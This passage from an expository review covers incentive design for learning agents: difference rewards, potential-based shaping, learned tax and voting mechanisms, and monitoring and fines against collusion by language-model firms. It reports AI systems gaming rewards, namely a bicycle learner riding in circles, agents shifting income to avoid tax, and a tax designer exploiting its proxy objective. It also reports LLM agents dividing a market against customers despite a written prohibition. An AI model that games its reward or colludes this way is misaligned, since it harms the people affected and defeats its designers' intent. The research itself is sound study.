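### Fitness for members of evolving teams

The same calculation can determine which agents to copy. Cook and Tumer evolved controllers for simulated rovers that had to work in several different teams. Each rover had its own population of 32 small neural networks. For 4,000 generations, the algorithm copied the better networks in each population and made random changes to the copies.

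The rovers started in the middle of an area with six sites worth between 0.1 and 1. A site counted only if at least two rovers were near it at the end. In one experiment, the researchers formed all five possible teams of four from a pool of five rovers. They then compared four ways to calculate fitness:

- the score of one randomly chosen team;
- the rover's difference reward in one randomly chosen team;
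- the total score of all the teams;
- the total of the rover's difference rewards across all the teams.

Selecting rovers on the total of the difference rewards worked best. In some of the 16 trials, the rovers achieved the maximum score in every team, with one pair going to the most valuable site and another pair to the next best. One rover usually went to the most valuable site, but chose the next best if two teammates were already heading to the first. Rovers selected on the total team score never learned the best behaviour, and those selected on a single team's score learned very little.

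The requirement for two rovers helps explain why the difference reward from a single team was not enough. A rover that reaches a valuable site alone has a difference reward of 0, the same as if it had stayed at the start. Once a second rover arrives, each gets credit for the site's full value, because the site only counts if both are there. The reward can therefore reinforce a partnership only after chance has brought the partners together. Testing a rover in more teams gives it more opportunities to meet a partner.

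Difference rewards require more testing, because the designer has to evaluate each team again without each of its members. When Cook and Tumer compared the two best methods after the same number of team evaluations, rewarding learners with the total team score worked better at first, but difference rewards eventually produced better teams. The designer may not need to test every team. With nine rovers in teams of six, there are 84 possible teams, and training on a random 21 of them gave about 90% of the performance of training on all 84. Performance fell sharply with ten teams or fewer. These figures come from a task with only a few useful roles, and a task with more roles would probably require more teams.

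### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Difference rewards identify which agent deserves credit, but an agent may also need to know which of its actions earned it. If reward comes only at the end of a long task, a learner may never reach it by chance. Designers therefore often add rewards for intermediate progress, a technique called reward shaping.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When the program received a reward for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, it learned to ride in circles, a well-known case of reward hacking that required no tampering. If the reward is 1 per metre of progress, a lap that takes the bicycle 20 metres closer and then 20 metres further away earns 20, and the program can repeat it for ever.

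Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such loops. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting (γ = 1), the circling bicycle would gain 20 on the way in and lose 20 on the way out, so the lap would earn nothing.

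The best policy stays the same because the extra rewards cancel out over time. On arriving in a state at step t + 1, the agent receives γ times its potential, discounted by γᵗ. On leaving, it pays the potential back, discounted by γᵗ⁺¹. The two amounts are equal, and this is true for every state along the way except the first, which the agent leaves without having arrived. Therefore

total reward with shaping = total reward without shaping − Φ(starting state).

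Every policy loses the same amount, so shaping does not change how policies rank. In tasks that end, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero, or the agent could gain by ending in a high-potential state.

Ng and colleagues also proved that extra rewards of any other form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Potential-based shaping is an exception to the discouraging results on proxies in the previous section, because the designer can add a large reward for an imperfect measure of progress without making a worse policy score higher than a better one.

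Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with shaping behaves just like one without shaping whose initial estimates for each state are higher by the state's potential. This holds if the learner chooses actions by comparing its estimates, as most do. Shaping therefore has the same effect as giving the learner initial guesses about which states are good. Helpful guesses speed up learning, and a single learner can eventually correct bad ones.

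### Shaping can change which equilibrium a team reaches

When several agents learn together, a bad initial opinion can have permanent effects. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves all the Nash equilibria of a game and adds no new ones. If everyone else's policy is fixed, the shaping rewards cancel out for each agent as they do for a single learner, so its best reply is unchanged. This is true however many agents receive shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) separately proved a similar result for games in which the players' interests may differ.

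But a game may have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with two Q-learners. One of them first chooses between a safe path, which earns 9, and a risky one. On the risky path, each agent picks one of two actions, and they earn 10 if their choices match but lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe path is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky path and matching on either action.

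The researchers ran each version of the experiment 100 times. Without shaping, the agents settled on the risky path with matching actions in 72% of runs. This rose to 100% when the shaping potential favoured matching actions. When it favoured mismatched actions, the agents took the safe path in every run.

The misleading potential could not make the agents settle on mismatching, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. They received a bonus when they mismatched but lost it on the next step. When the agents could instead keep a bonus of 30 for mismatching, the bonus exceeded the loss from mismatching by 20, and they learned to mismatch.

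Thus potential-based shaping changes where learning starts, which may put the agents in a different basin of attraction. The bad potential reduced the team's reward only slightly here because the safe path earned almost as much as the best one. If the safe path had earned much less, the same mistake would have reduced the reward more. The theorem guarantees that shaping won't create a bad equilibrium, but shaping can still steer the team into one that already exists.

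Devlin and colleagues combined shaping with difference rewards. On the beach, they gave each agent a potential that favoured a particular section, and the agents converged 23.8 times faster than with difference rewards alone, though this potential nearly specified the solution. The result on the large grid is more impressive, because the potential only encouraged agents to move away from the centre and contained no information about where the sites were. Adding it improved the performance of difference rewards by 196%, and the combination outperformed local rewards with or without shaping. But on the beach, a potential that encouraged slight overcrowding made the final result worse.

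Unlike potential-based shaping, difference rewards are not guaranteed to preserve a task's equilibria. In a task with several steps, an agent's actions may affect what its teammates do later, so the amount subtracted from its later rewards may depend on its own earlier actions. Devlin and colleagues infer from the theorem of Ng and colleagues that difference rewards must change the equilibria in some tasks. For designers who need the guarantee, they suggest giving each agent the team score plus potential-based shaping, with the team's value without that agent as the potential. This did better than the team score alone on both the beach and the grid.

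### Rewarding everyone for the weakest member's result

All these methods try to maximise the team's total, however unevenly the agents contribute to it. *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) tests a simple reward for designers who also care about equality. Four agents collect food in a room, and each agent's reward is the smallest amount any of them collected. The researchers compared this minimum reward with rewards based on the group's mean and maximum.

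The researchers evolved populations of 100 agents for 50,000 generations and repeated each experiment 40 times. Some groups consisted of four copies of one agent, and others of agents drawn at random from the population. Groups of copies collected the most food when the researchers selected them on the mean or the minimum, with no statistically significant difference between the two. Selecting on the minimum led to a much more equal distribution of food. Selecting on the maximum usually produced groups in which one agent held most of the food.

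Q-learning in a smaller room gave similar results. A single policy controlling all four agents did better than four separate policies under every reward, and the minimum again gave the most equal shares.

The advantage of copies and shared policies makes sense, because the minimum is a poor reward for agents that learn separately. If four agents collect 5, 7, 8 and 9 units, each receives a reward of 5. The other three can collect more without changing the reward, and can raise it only by helping the weakest agent. When one policy controls the whole group, or all the members are copies, there is no need to work out which agent deserves the credit.

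The paper's abstract claims that the minimum reward improves overall efficiency, but the comparison with the mean does not support this. At best, equality reduced efficiency only slightly in this task, where all four agents had the same abilities. The minimum can also rank groups badly if the designer cares about the total. A group whose agents collect 5 units of food each scores higher than one whose agents collect 4, 10, 10 and 10, although the first group collects 20 in total and the second collects 34. One broken robot could keep the reward low for an otherwise excellent team.

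### Letting a language model write the rewards

Difference rewards require a way to calculate what the team's value would be without each agent, and shaping requires a good potential. Both can take a lot of work. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) used a large language model to do this work. Earlier systems had used language models to write rewards mainly for single agents, such as individual robots.

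The task was Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two agents fetch ingredients, cook soup and deliver it. They receive a joint reward of 20 for each delivery and nothing for the steps before it. The language model read a description of the task and wrote four short programs that gave each agent extra rewards. The researchers trained a new pair of agents with each program and measured how well the pair did on the original reward alone. The model then received the results and wrote four more programs.

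It also received three measurements of how the extra rewards worked: how evenly they were divided between the agents, whether both agents tended to receive them at the same time, and how closely the agents' actions depended on each other. The agents learned, and the reward programs changed through a kind of selection in which only the original reward determined the winner.

The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode in four kitchens.

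| Kitchen | Original reward only | Best program, first round | Best program, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.15 | 5.10 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |

The gains were proportionally largest in the two kitchens where agents trained on the original reward hardly delivered anything. In Forced Coordination, neither agent can make soup unless the other passes it items. There, the later programs divided the extra rewards more evenly, which may have helped both agents learn their roles.

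One of the baseline figures for Coordination Ring is doubtful, though the improvement is large whichever is right. Urgun and Gungor report an average reward of 13, but 0.15 deliveries at a reward of 20 each would give only 3. They say deliveries rose nearly twelvefold, which matches the rise in reward from 13 to 153, but their delivery figures imply a 51-fold increase.

It is less clear how well the language model designs rewards. Urgun and Gungor compared its programs only with the original reward, which is a weak baseline because it does not reward intermediate steps. A simple handwritten bonus for putting ingredients in a pot, or a difference reward, might have achieved much of the gain. They also picked the best of several programs, so luck may account for part of its advantage. The variation they report is between test episodes, not between repeated training runs, and they do not name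 the language model, which makes the experiment difficult to repeat.

The programs' extra rewards did not have to be potential-based, so they could have changed the equilibria of the game. The selection step offers some protection. If a program led the agents to repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion for a bonus, they would deliver no soup and the program would not be selected. This works only if the designer can measure the desired outcome, which is easy when the goal is to deliver soup.

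## Simulations and human experiments in which the designer learns

A designer that owns every agent can set their rewards directly. When the agents have their own interests, the designer can only add incentives to the payoffs they already receive, and it may not know how large those incentives need to be. Several research groups have therefore built learning programs that act as the designer and work out the incentives from experience.

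### Two nested loops

When the designer also learns, the system has two nested learning loops. In the inner loop, the agents adjust their policies to the current incentives, and in the outer loop, the designer adjusts the incentives based on how the agents have changed or are about to change.

The main difficulty is that agents respond to incentives with a delay. When the designer starts paying for cooperation, the agents have not yet learned about the payment, so they behave as before and the designer sees only a cost in that round. By the time they respond, the designer may be offering something else. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which credits its rewards to what it did in the same round or game, will struggle to connect the payment with the later cooperation. The agents also keep changing as they learn. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out in their review *Deep mechanism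 design* that if the designer and the agents learn at similar speeds, the incentives always suit the agents' past behaviour rather than their present behaviour.

The designer can deal with this by predicting the agents' next learning step or by keeping the incentives fixed until the agents have had time to learn.

### Looking one learning step ahead

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) uses a designer that relies on prediction. The designer watches the players of a social dilemma and gives them extra rewards and penalties to maximise welfare V, the sum of the players' original payoffs.

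Let θᵢ be the number that sets player i's policy, Vᵢ the player's expected payoff from the game, and Pᵢ its expected payment from the designer. The payment depends on φ, a number that sets the designer's incentive rule. Each player takes a small step in the direction that raises its own total reward:

Δθᵢ = η ∂(Vᵢ + Pᵢ)/∂θᵢ,

where η is the step size and ∂/∂θᵢ means the rate of change as θᵢ changes.

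Welfare depends on what the players do, so changing φ has no immediate effect on it. The designer therefore considers welfare after the players' next step, which for small steps is approximately

V + Σᵢ Δθᵢ × ∂V/∂θᵢ.

The designer can influence this only through the payments' contribution to each Δθᵢ. It therefore changes φ in proportion to

Σᵢ η × ∂²Pᵢ/∂φ∂θᵢ × ∂V/∂θᵢ.

The second-derivative term measures how much a change in the rule would alter the payment's incentive for player i to move in a given direction. The last term measures how much welfare would rise if the player moved in that direction. When both terms are positive, the designer strengthens the incentive.

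In Baumann and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 3, and each player gets 1 if both defect. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.25, which makes welfare 3, and adjust this probability directly with a step size of 0.1. Without a bonus, each lowers it to 0.15 and welfare falls to 2.6. With a bonus b for cooperating, each player's step is 0.1(b − 1), and welfare after the step is 2.6 + 0.4b. A designer following the formula therefore raises the bonus even while it is below 1 and cooperation is still falling. A designer that waited for cooperation to rise would see no success until the bonus passed 1.

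### Whether cooperation lasts

Baumann and colleagues tested this on pairs of learners that each began with a 25% chance of cooperating. They capped each payment at 3 and charged the designer a small cost for paying. After 4,000 rounds, they switched the designer off and let the players continue for another 4,000. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, and Chicken, which has the same structure as the hawk–dove game, with defectors as the aggressive players. The table shows how likely both players were to cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

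| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No designer | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With designer | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 rounds after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

The results fit the theory of temporary subsidies. Cooperation continued after the designer stopped intervening in the stag hunt, where the threshold is 50% with these payoffs, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. The results for Chicken varied widely between runs.

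The prisoner's dilemma needs a permanent designer, but the designer does not have to keep spending heavily. At first, the designer rewarded cooperation. Once most players cooperated, it switched to penalising defection, and its spending fell towards zero as defection became rare. This matches Duong and colleagues' result that punishment is cheaper when defectors are few.

These figures come from simulations in which the designer knew the players' policies and learning rule exactly. When it had to estimate the effects of its payments from play, mutual cooperation reached only 61% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52% in Chicken, though it still reached 96% in the stag hunt. The designer also paid out between four and eleven times as much per round. Baumann and colleagues suggested inferring the players' policies from their actions but did not test this.

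They also tested a designer that could only move rewards from one player to the other. Mutual cooperation stayed at 99% in Chicken but fell to 91% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69% in the stag hunt, where results varied widely between runs. Such a designer cannot reward both players for hunting stag together, because it must take from one whatever it gives the other.

### Agents that pay one another

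Agents can also use this kind of learning without a central designer. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent has an incentive function, separate from its policy, that sets how much it rewards each of the others for their actions. The agents first play a game and update their policies on their own payoffs plus any rewards they received from others. They then play again, and each adjusts its incentive function according to how the others' new behaviour affected its own payoff, minus a penalty for giving rewards. Each agent thus measures the effect of its rewards after the recipients have learned from them, whereas Baumann and colleagues' designer predicts the effect beforehand.

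One of their tests is a game called Escape Room. In the two-agent version, an agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if the other agent pulls a lever and loses 1. Ordinary learners earn nothing, because neither has a reason to pull the lever. If one agent gave the other slightly more than 1 for pulling it, pulling would be worthwhile and the giver would keep almost 9. Adding a "give reward" action to ordinary learners doesn't solve the problem, because of the delay, but agents with incentive functions consistently found the best outcome. They also found a nearly optimal division of labour in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody clears away waste. Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if they can calculate their updates exactly.

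The researchers also ran a version in which agents build models of one another from observed behaviour, so they don't need access to one another's programs. This partly answers the objection to Baumann and colleagues' method, though each agent still has to know that the others are reinforcement learners. Another concern is that each agent rewards others for whatever benefits itself. In Escape Room this also benefits the group, but two sellers could use the same method to reward each other for keeping prices high.

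### From small games to larger ones

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, returned to a central designer that maximises the group's welfare. It learns by calculating how its incentives change the agents' updates, and then checks the result in the next round of play. (The "meta-gradient" is the slope of welfare with respect to the incentives, traced through the agents' own learning.)

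In an Escape Room with five agents, two have to pull levers so that the other three can leave. The three who leave earn 30 in total. Subtracting 2 in penalties for pulling the levers and slightly more than 2 in payments makes the best possible score almost 26. The designer reached this score, and also the optimum of about 40 with ten agents and five levers. A designer that used ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one run out of eight, and that run had the same random seed that the researchers had used to tune it. This designer had almost nothing to learn from, because payments too small to cover the penalty for pulling a lever bring no rewards from the game.

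Baumann and colleagues' method became numerically unstable in these longer games, so their results may not extend beyond simple games. The newer method extends further, but it had direct access to the agents' policies in these experiments.

### Learned taxes

In the most ambitious of these projects, the designer sets income taxes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates an economy of four or ten agents that collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Skilled agents earn more per house. Every agent dislikes work and values each extra coin less than the last. A simulation lasts ten tax years of 100 days each. At the start of each year, the designer sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and it later shares the revenue equally among the agents. The designer can see the agents' trades but not their skills.

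In one version, the designer maximises productivity times equality. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all agents have the same amount.

Training was unstable when the agents and the designer learned at the same time. An agent that faces high taxes and tiring work before it has learned to earn much may stop working. The researchers therefore phased in the tiring effects of work, and then the taxes. They also had the designer set nearly random tax rates at first, so that the agents learned to respond to many tax systems before the designer began to optimise the rates.

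They checked the learned tax rates in a one-step economy where each agent chooses only how much to work. The economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best tax rates in that setting, and the learned rates closely matched it. In one of the full economies with four agents, the learned taxes raised the product of productivity and equality by 12% compared with Saez's formula. When the designer instead maximised the agents' average utility, with more weight on the poor, the gain was 8%.

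The agents learned to game the taxes by shifting income between years. Tacchetti and colleagues report that the original study produced rates above 50% at every income, and as high as 80% on lower incomes. When rates fall as income rises, an agent owes less tax if it earns everything in one year. Suppose the rate is 80% on the first 10 coins and 50% on the rest. An agent that earns 10 coins in each of two years pays 16 in tax, while one that earns 20 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 13. The learned taxes still beat the alternatives. The designer had trained on agents that shifted income this way, whereas Saez's formula does not account for it.

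It is less certain that the gains are robust. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the main parts of the AI Economist for their 2022 paper and ran it four times on a smaller map. Unlike the original, their version did not achieve higher welfare than a fixed schedule modelled on US federal taxes. They suspect that the gradual introduction of taxes is hard to tune. Their own designer did better than both, mainly by raising productivity, although welfare collapsed in one of its four runs when the agents had first been trained without taxes. This reconstruction by a rival team suggests that the 12% depends on details of the training, but it does not refute the original result.

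### When the designer's own objective misleads it

Yang and colleagues also found their tax designer exploiting its objective. After about 1,300 episodes, it was taxing skilled agents so heavily that everyone ended up with nearly the same income. Equality rose sharply before production fell, and measured welfare peaked. The agents then learned that high earnings were not worth the effort, and production reached its lowest point by about episode 8,900. The designer later changed its taxes and production recovered.

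This designer updated its taxes after every learning step by the agents, before the damage appeared, so it was in effect using welfare one step ahead as a proxy for long-run welfare. More training corrected the mistake because production eventually affected the score, but it could not have corrected an objective that omitted something important.

Productivity times equality is only one measure of welfare. An economy with 100 coins and an equality of 0.5 scores the same as one with 62.5 coins and an equality of 0.8, but people may reasonably disagree about whether the two are equally good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of tax systems depends on the measure chosen. The ranking also depends on how agents can respond in the simulation, which leaves out options real taxpayers have, such as emigrating or hiding income.

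Zheng and colleagues argue that their approach escapes the Lucas critique, the objection that data collected under old policies can't be used to predict how people will behave under new ones. Their agents adapt to each new tax, but that helps in setting policy for people only if people adapt in the same way. The researchers warn against applying their results to any real economy.

### Steering a group through one agent

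A designer may not need to give incentives to every agent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, guide a single agent and let the others adapt to it. Unlike the agents above, theirs share a team reward, so they have no conflict of interest. But several equilibria may serve the team equally well, and the designer prefers one of them. The guided agent receives an extra reward for the preferred behaviour. It also receives a small neural network that combines its observations with the designer's guidance and passes the result to its learning algorithm.

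The researchers tested this on a simulated navigation task and on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. In Hanabi, the designer wanted the team to adopt a particular convention that human players use. Teams with one guided agent adopted it, but teams without guidance mostly didn't. Guiding every agent led to similar scores on the main task but often did not produce the preferred behaviour. Liu and colleagues think this is because it is hard to give many agents extra goals that don't conflict. The extra reward alone established the convention, but teams without the additional network did worse at the main task.

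Like potential-based shaping, this method can help a team reach one equilibrium instead of another, so it suits problems like the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma. The designer must also know how the agents' decisions depend on one another, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to specify in realistic settings.

### Testing learned rules on people

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) avoided having the designer and the simulated participants adapt to each other at the same time by keeping the designer's rule fixed while the participants learned. The designer then changed the rule based on how well it had worked over the whole learning period, and started again with new participants.

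There are two versions of the designer. One can calculate how its rule affects each step of the participants' learning. The other, which needs no access to the participants' inner workings, tries many random variations of its rule and moves towards those that led to good results. In 12 simple two-player games, where the designer was itself one of the players, both versions beat the best alternative strategy in the prisoner's dilemma and matched it in the other games.

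The second version answers the objection that a designer must see inside the agents, but it needs more data than anyone could collect from people. With the reported settings of 10,000 updates and 256 trials per update, the designer observed more than 2.5 million complete learning histories. The designer therefore still needs simulated learners that resemble the real ones.

For a test with people, the researchers used an investment game. Each of four players receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the designer's rule divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

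The first version of the designer learned a rule meant to maximise the players' total earnings. Balaguer and colleagues compared it with equal division, random division, and division in proportion to either the amount or the fraction of their money that each player contributed. The learned rule led to the highest total earnings both in simulation and with 236 groups of people. However, many participants dropped out, and the researchers substituted random actions for theirs. The researchers excluded these random actions, which made up 39% of all responses, from the analysis, but the remaining players had still been responding to them. The human result is encouraging, but it needs to be replicated with fewer dropouts.

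### A rule trained on votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used the same game but trained the designer to win votes. Each round, one "head" player received 10 coins and three "tail" players received the same amount as one another, between 2 and 10 coins. The researchers chose three rival rules with roots in political philosophy. The table shows what each rule would pay if the head player contributed 5 of their 10 coins and each tail player contributed both of their 2 coins, making a fund of 17.6 coins after growth.

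| Rule | Divides the fund | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By fraction of endowment contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The designer has to please the tail players without discouraging the head player, who supplies much of the money. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player in this example puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5. In an experiment with 756 people, tail players learned to contribute more under that rule, but head players did not.

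To train the designer, the researchers first collected data from about 4,000 people and used it to train neural networks that imitated human players. These simulated players voted for whichever of two rules paid them more relative to their endowments, and the designer learned a rule that maximised their votes. The researchers then tested the rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

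In the final tests, each group of four played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted between them. A rule's chance of being used in a paid bonus game equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
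| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

(The votes against the first three rivals add up to 3,260, although the paper reports 2,508 participants for that experiment.) The learned rule's narrow lead over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared when endowments were most unequal. There it got 47.4% of the vote, which is not reliably different from half. Both rules reward players for the fraction of their endowment they contribute, but the learned rule returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of theirs.

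The most direct test of whether simulated agents respond as real ones do came from a second designer, trained in the same way but with agents that learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitations of people. When endowments were unequal, its rule paid mostly the three tail players. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the tail players. Among the 736 people who tried both rules, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitations. With equal endowments there was no reliable difference. These rational agents were therefore an adequate model of people when endowments were equal, but a poor one when endowments were unequal and fairness was at stake.

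For the last comparison, the researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour as referees who would divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The 244 new players who judged them still preferred the learned rule. The referees had responded less to how much each player contributed, and in particular gave tail players too little for generous contributions.

### Votes, imitations and strategic players

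The simulated votes were also a proxy. Because the imitations voted on payouts relative to endowments, a coin paid to a tail player with 2 coins counted five times as much as a coin paid to the head player. The researchers checked this proxy against real votes, and the real votes supported it. A rule's popularity does not settle whether a society should want it. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority and suggest building protections for minorities into the designer's objective. It also matters who votes, and the voters here were users of crowdsourcing platforms in the UK and the US.

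Another weakness of imitations is that they are trained on people's behavior under earlier rules, but the designer needs to know how people will behave under a rule nobody has tried. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later method, HCMD-zero, that reduces this problem. It starts from a random rule, collects human votes, trains imitations on them, improves the rule, and tests it on new people. After about seven cycles, it had produced a rule more popular than strong human-designed rivals.

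Even so, imitations may miss sudden shifts from one equilibrium to another. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of telephones, which spread much faster once enough people owned one. Similarly, a designer could not use imitations of people who had only played among hare hunters to predict what would happen if most of the group switched to stag.

Later work has done less to address players who understand what the designer is doing. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that neither the learned rules nor the learning process is guaranteed to withstand strategic behaviour. A head player who knew that the designer was collecting data could refuse to contribute for a while, hoping that the next rule would offer head players more.

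## Experiments with language-model agents that are told the incentives

The simulated learners in the last two sections learned by trial and error which actions were rewarded. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses actions in response to a written prompt, so the agent can read a description of the incentives and reason about them before it acts. This could make steering much faster, because an agent that understands a fine does not have to pay it hundreds of times to learn from it. But it also makes experiments harder to interpret, because the agent can learn from a notice about a fine both what the designer wants and what disobedience costs, and may respond to either.

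### How two firms divide a market

Several of these experiments concern collusion, where the designer wants to stop agents from cooperating at other people's expense. In Cournot competition, a standard economic model, firms choose how much to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with two firms and two products, A and B. If the firms together make Q units of a product, each unit sells for 100 − Q/2. In one setup, the first firm can make A for 40 per unit and B for 50, while the second can make A for 50 and B for 40.

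In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to produce and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444. But if each firm makes only its lower-cost product, it can act as a monopolist, selling 60 units at 70 and earning 1,800. Economists call this market division, and competition authorities treat it as illegal.

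Once the firms have divided the market, each could earn more in the current round by also making 20 units of the other's product, which would lower that product's price to 60. The table shows what a firm earns.

| Your choice | Rival stays out of your market | Rival enters your market |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the rival's market | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Enter the rival's market | 2,000 | 1,400 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but here the customers benefit when the firms defect. Repeating the game can make it worthwhile for the firms to stay out of each other's markets, as in the repeated games of the first section.

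Lin and colleagues ran the market for 50 rounds but did not tell the agents how many rounds there would be. They asked each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, showed it the results of recent rounds, and let it write notes to itself. The agents could not communicate, and the prompt did not suggest colluding. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only producer of one product. Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid, was 73% of its level in the Nash equilibrium. Many of the six models tested divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to harm consumers.

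Lin and colleagues suggest that firms stayed out of each other's markets because they expected retaliation. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that this can't be inferred from the outcome alone. They copied running markets, forced one agent in the copy to cheat, and compared its rival's reaction with what happened in the original. In a pricing game, only one of nine agents that relied on prompts alone punished the cheater. The others that kept prices high mostly followed fixed rules that didn't depend on the market. This matters to a designer because a fine can influence an agent that weighs profits but may not affect one that follows a fixed rule.

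### A prohibition compared with monitoring and fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used the market of Lin and colleagues to compare three regimes:

- no rules against collusion;
- a written prohibition in each agent's prompt, with no penalties;
- monitoring, with warnings, fines, suspensions and credits for improvement.

The prohibition covered coordinated output, market division and artificial shortages. It included a warning that someone might monitor the agents, but also an instruction for each agent to maximise its own firm's profit.

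Under the third regime, a simple program checked whether firms changed output together, produced nearly the same amounts, specialised in one product or dominated a market. It first warned a firm. If the pattern continued, it fined the firm 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. The program could also suspend a firm for several rounds. A firm could earn credits towards lower fines after two rounds in a less concentrated market.

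In theory, the fines are large enough to deter collusion. In the example above, dividing the market raises a firm's profit by about 356 per round. A fine of 35% on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so dividing the market is unprofitable if the firm expects to be fined in more than about 56% of rounds. With a fine of 100%, a 20% chance of being fined is enough.

The researchers tested three models from 2025 in six configurations. Both firms used the same model in three of these and different models in the other three. Each configuration was run 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. The researchers gave each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their Nash equilibrium levels. Complete division of the market counts as tier 4. The table shows the mean tier.

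| Models | No rules | Prohibition | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4 Fast | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the prohibition and 5.6% with monitoring and fines. Runs with monitoring and fines had the lowest mean tier in every configuration. Runs with the same models and prompts tend to be similar, so the researchers also treated each configuration as a single observation. This gave a p-value of 0.03, the lowest their test can produce with six comparisons.

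The prohibition had no reliable effect. The mean tier fell in four configurations, most for Grok-4 Fast, and rose in two, most for GPT-5 Mini. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions do not constrain agents under pressure to make a profit. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one wording of the prohibition, especially as they had tried several versions of the fines and credits before choosing one for the main experiment.

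### Did the fines or the notices change behaviour?

The third regime also gave the agents much more information. Before each round, every firm read a notice about its own standing and its rival's, any penalties it had paid, and how to recover. The notice told firms to "diversify across commodities", which is close to an instruction to produce the outcome the researchers were measuring. An agent might have followed this advice even if no fines had been charged. No regime had notices without fines or fines without notices, so the difference between 3.02 and 1.82 measures the effect of the third regime as a whole.

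The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so agents kept breaking the rules after reading about them, at least for a while. These counts do not show how much of the later improvement came from losing money and how much from repeated reminders.

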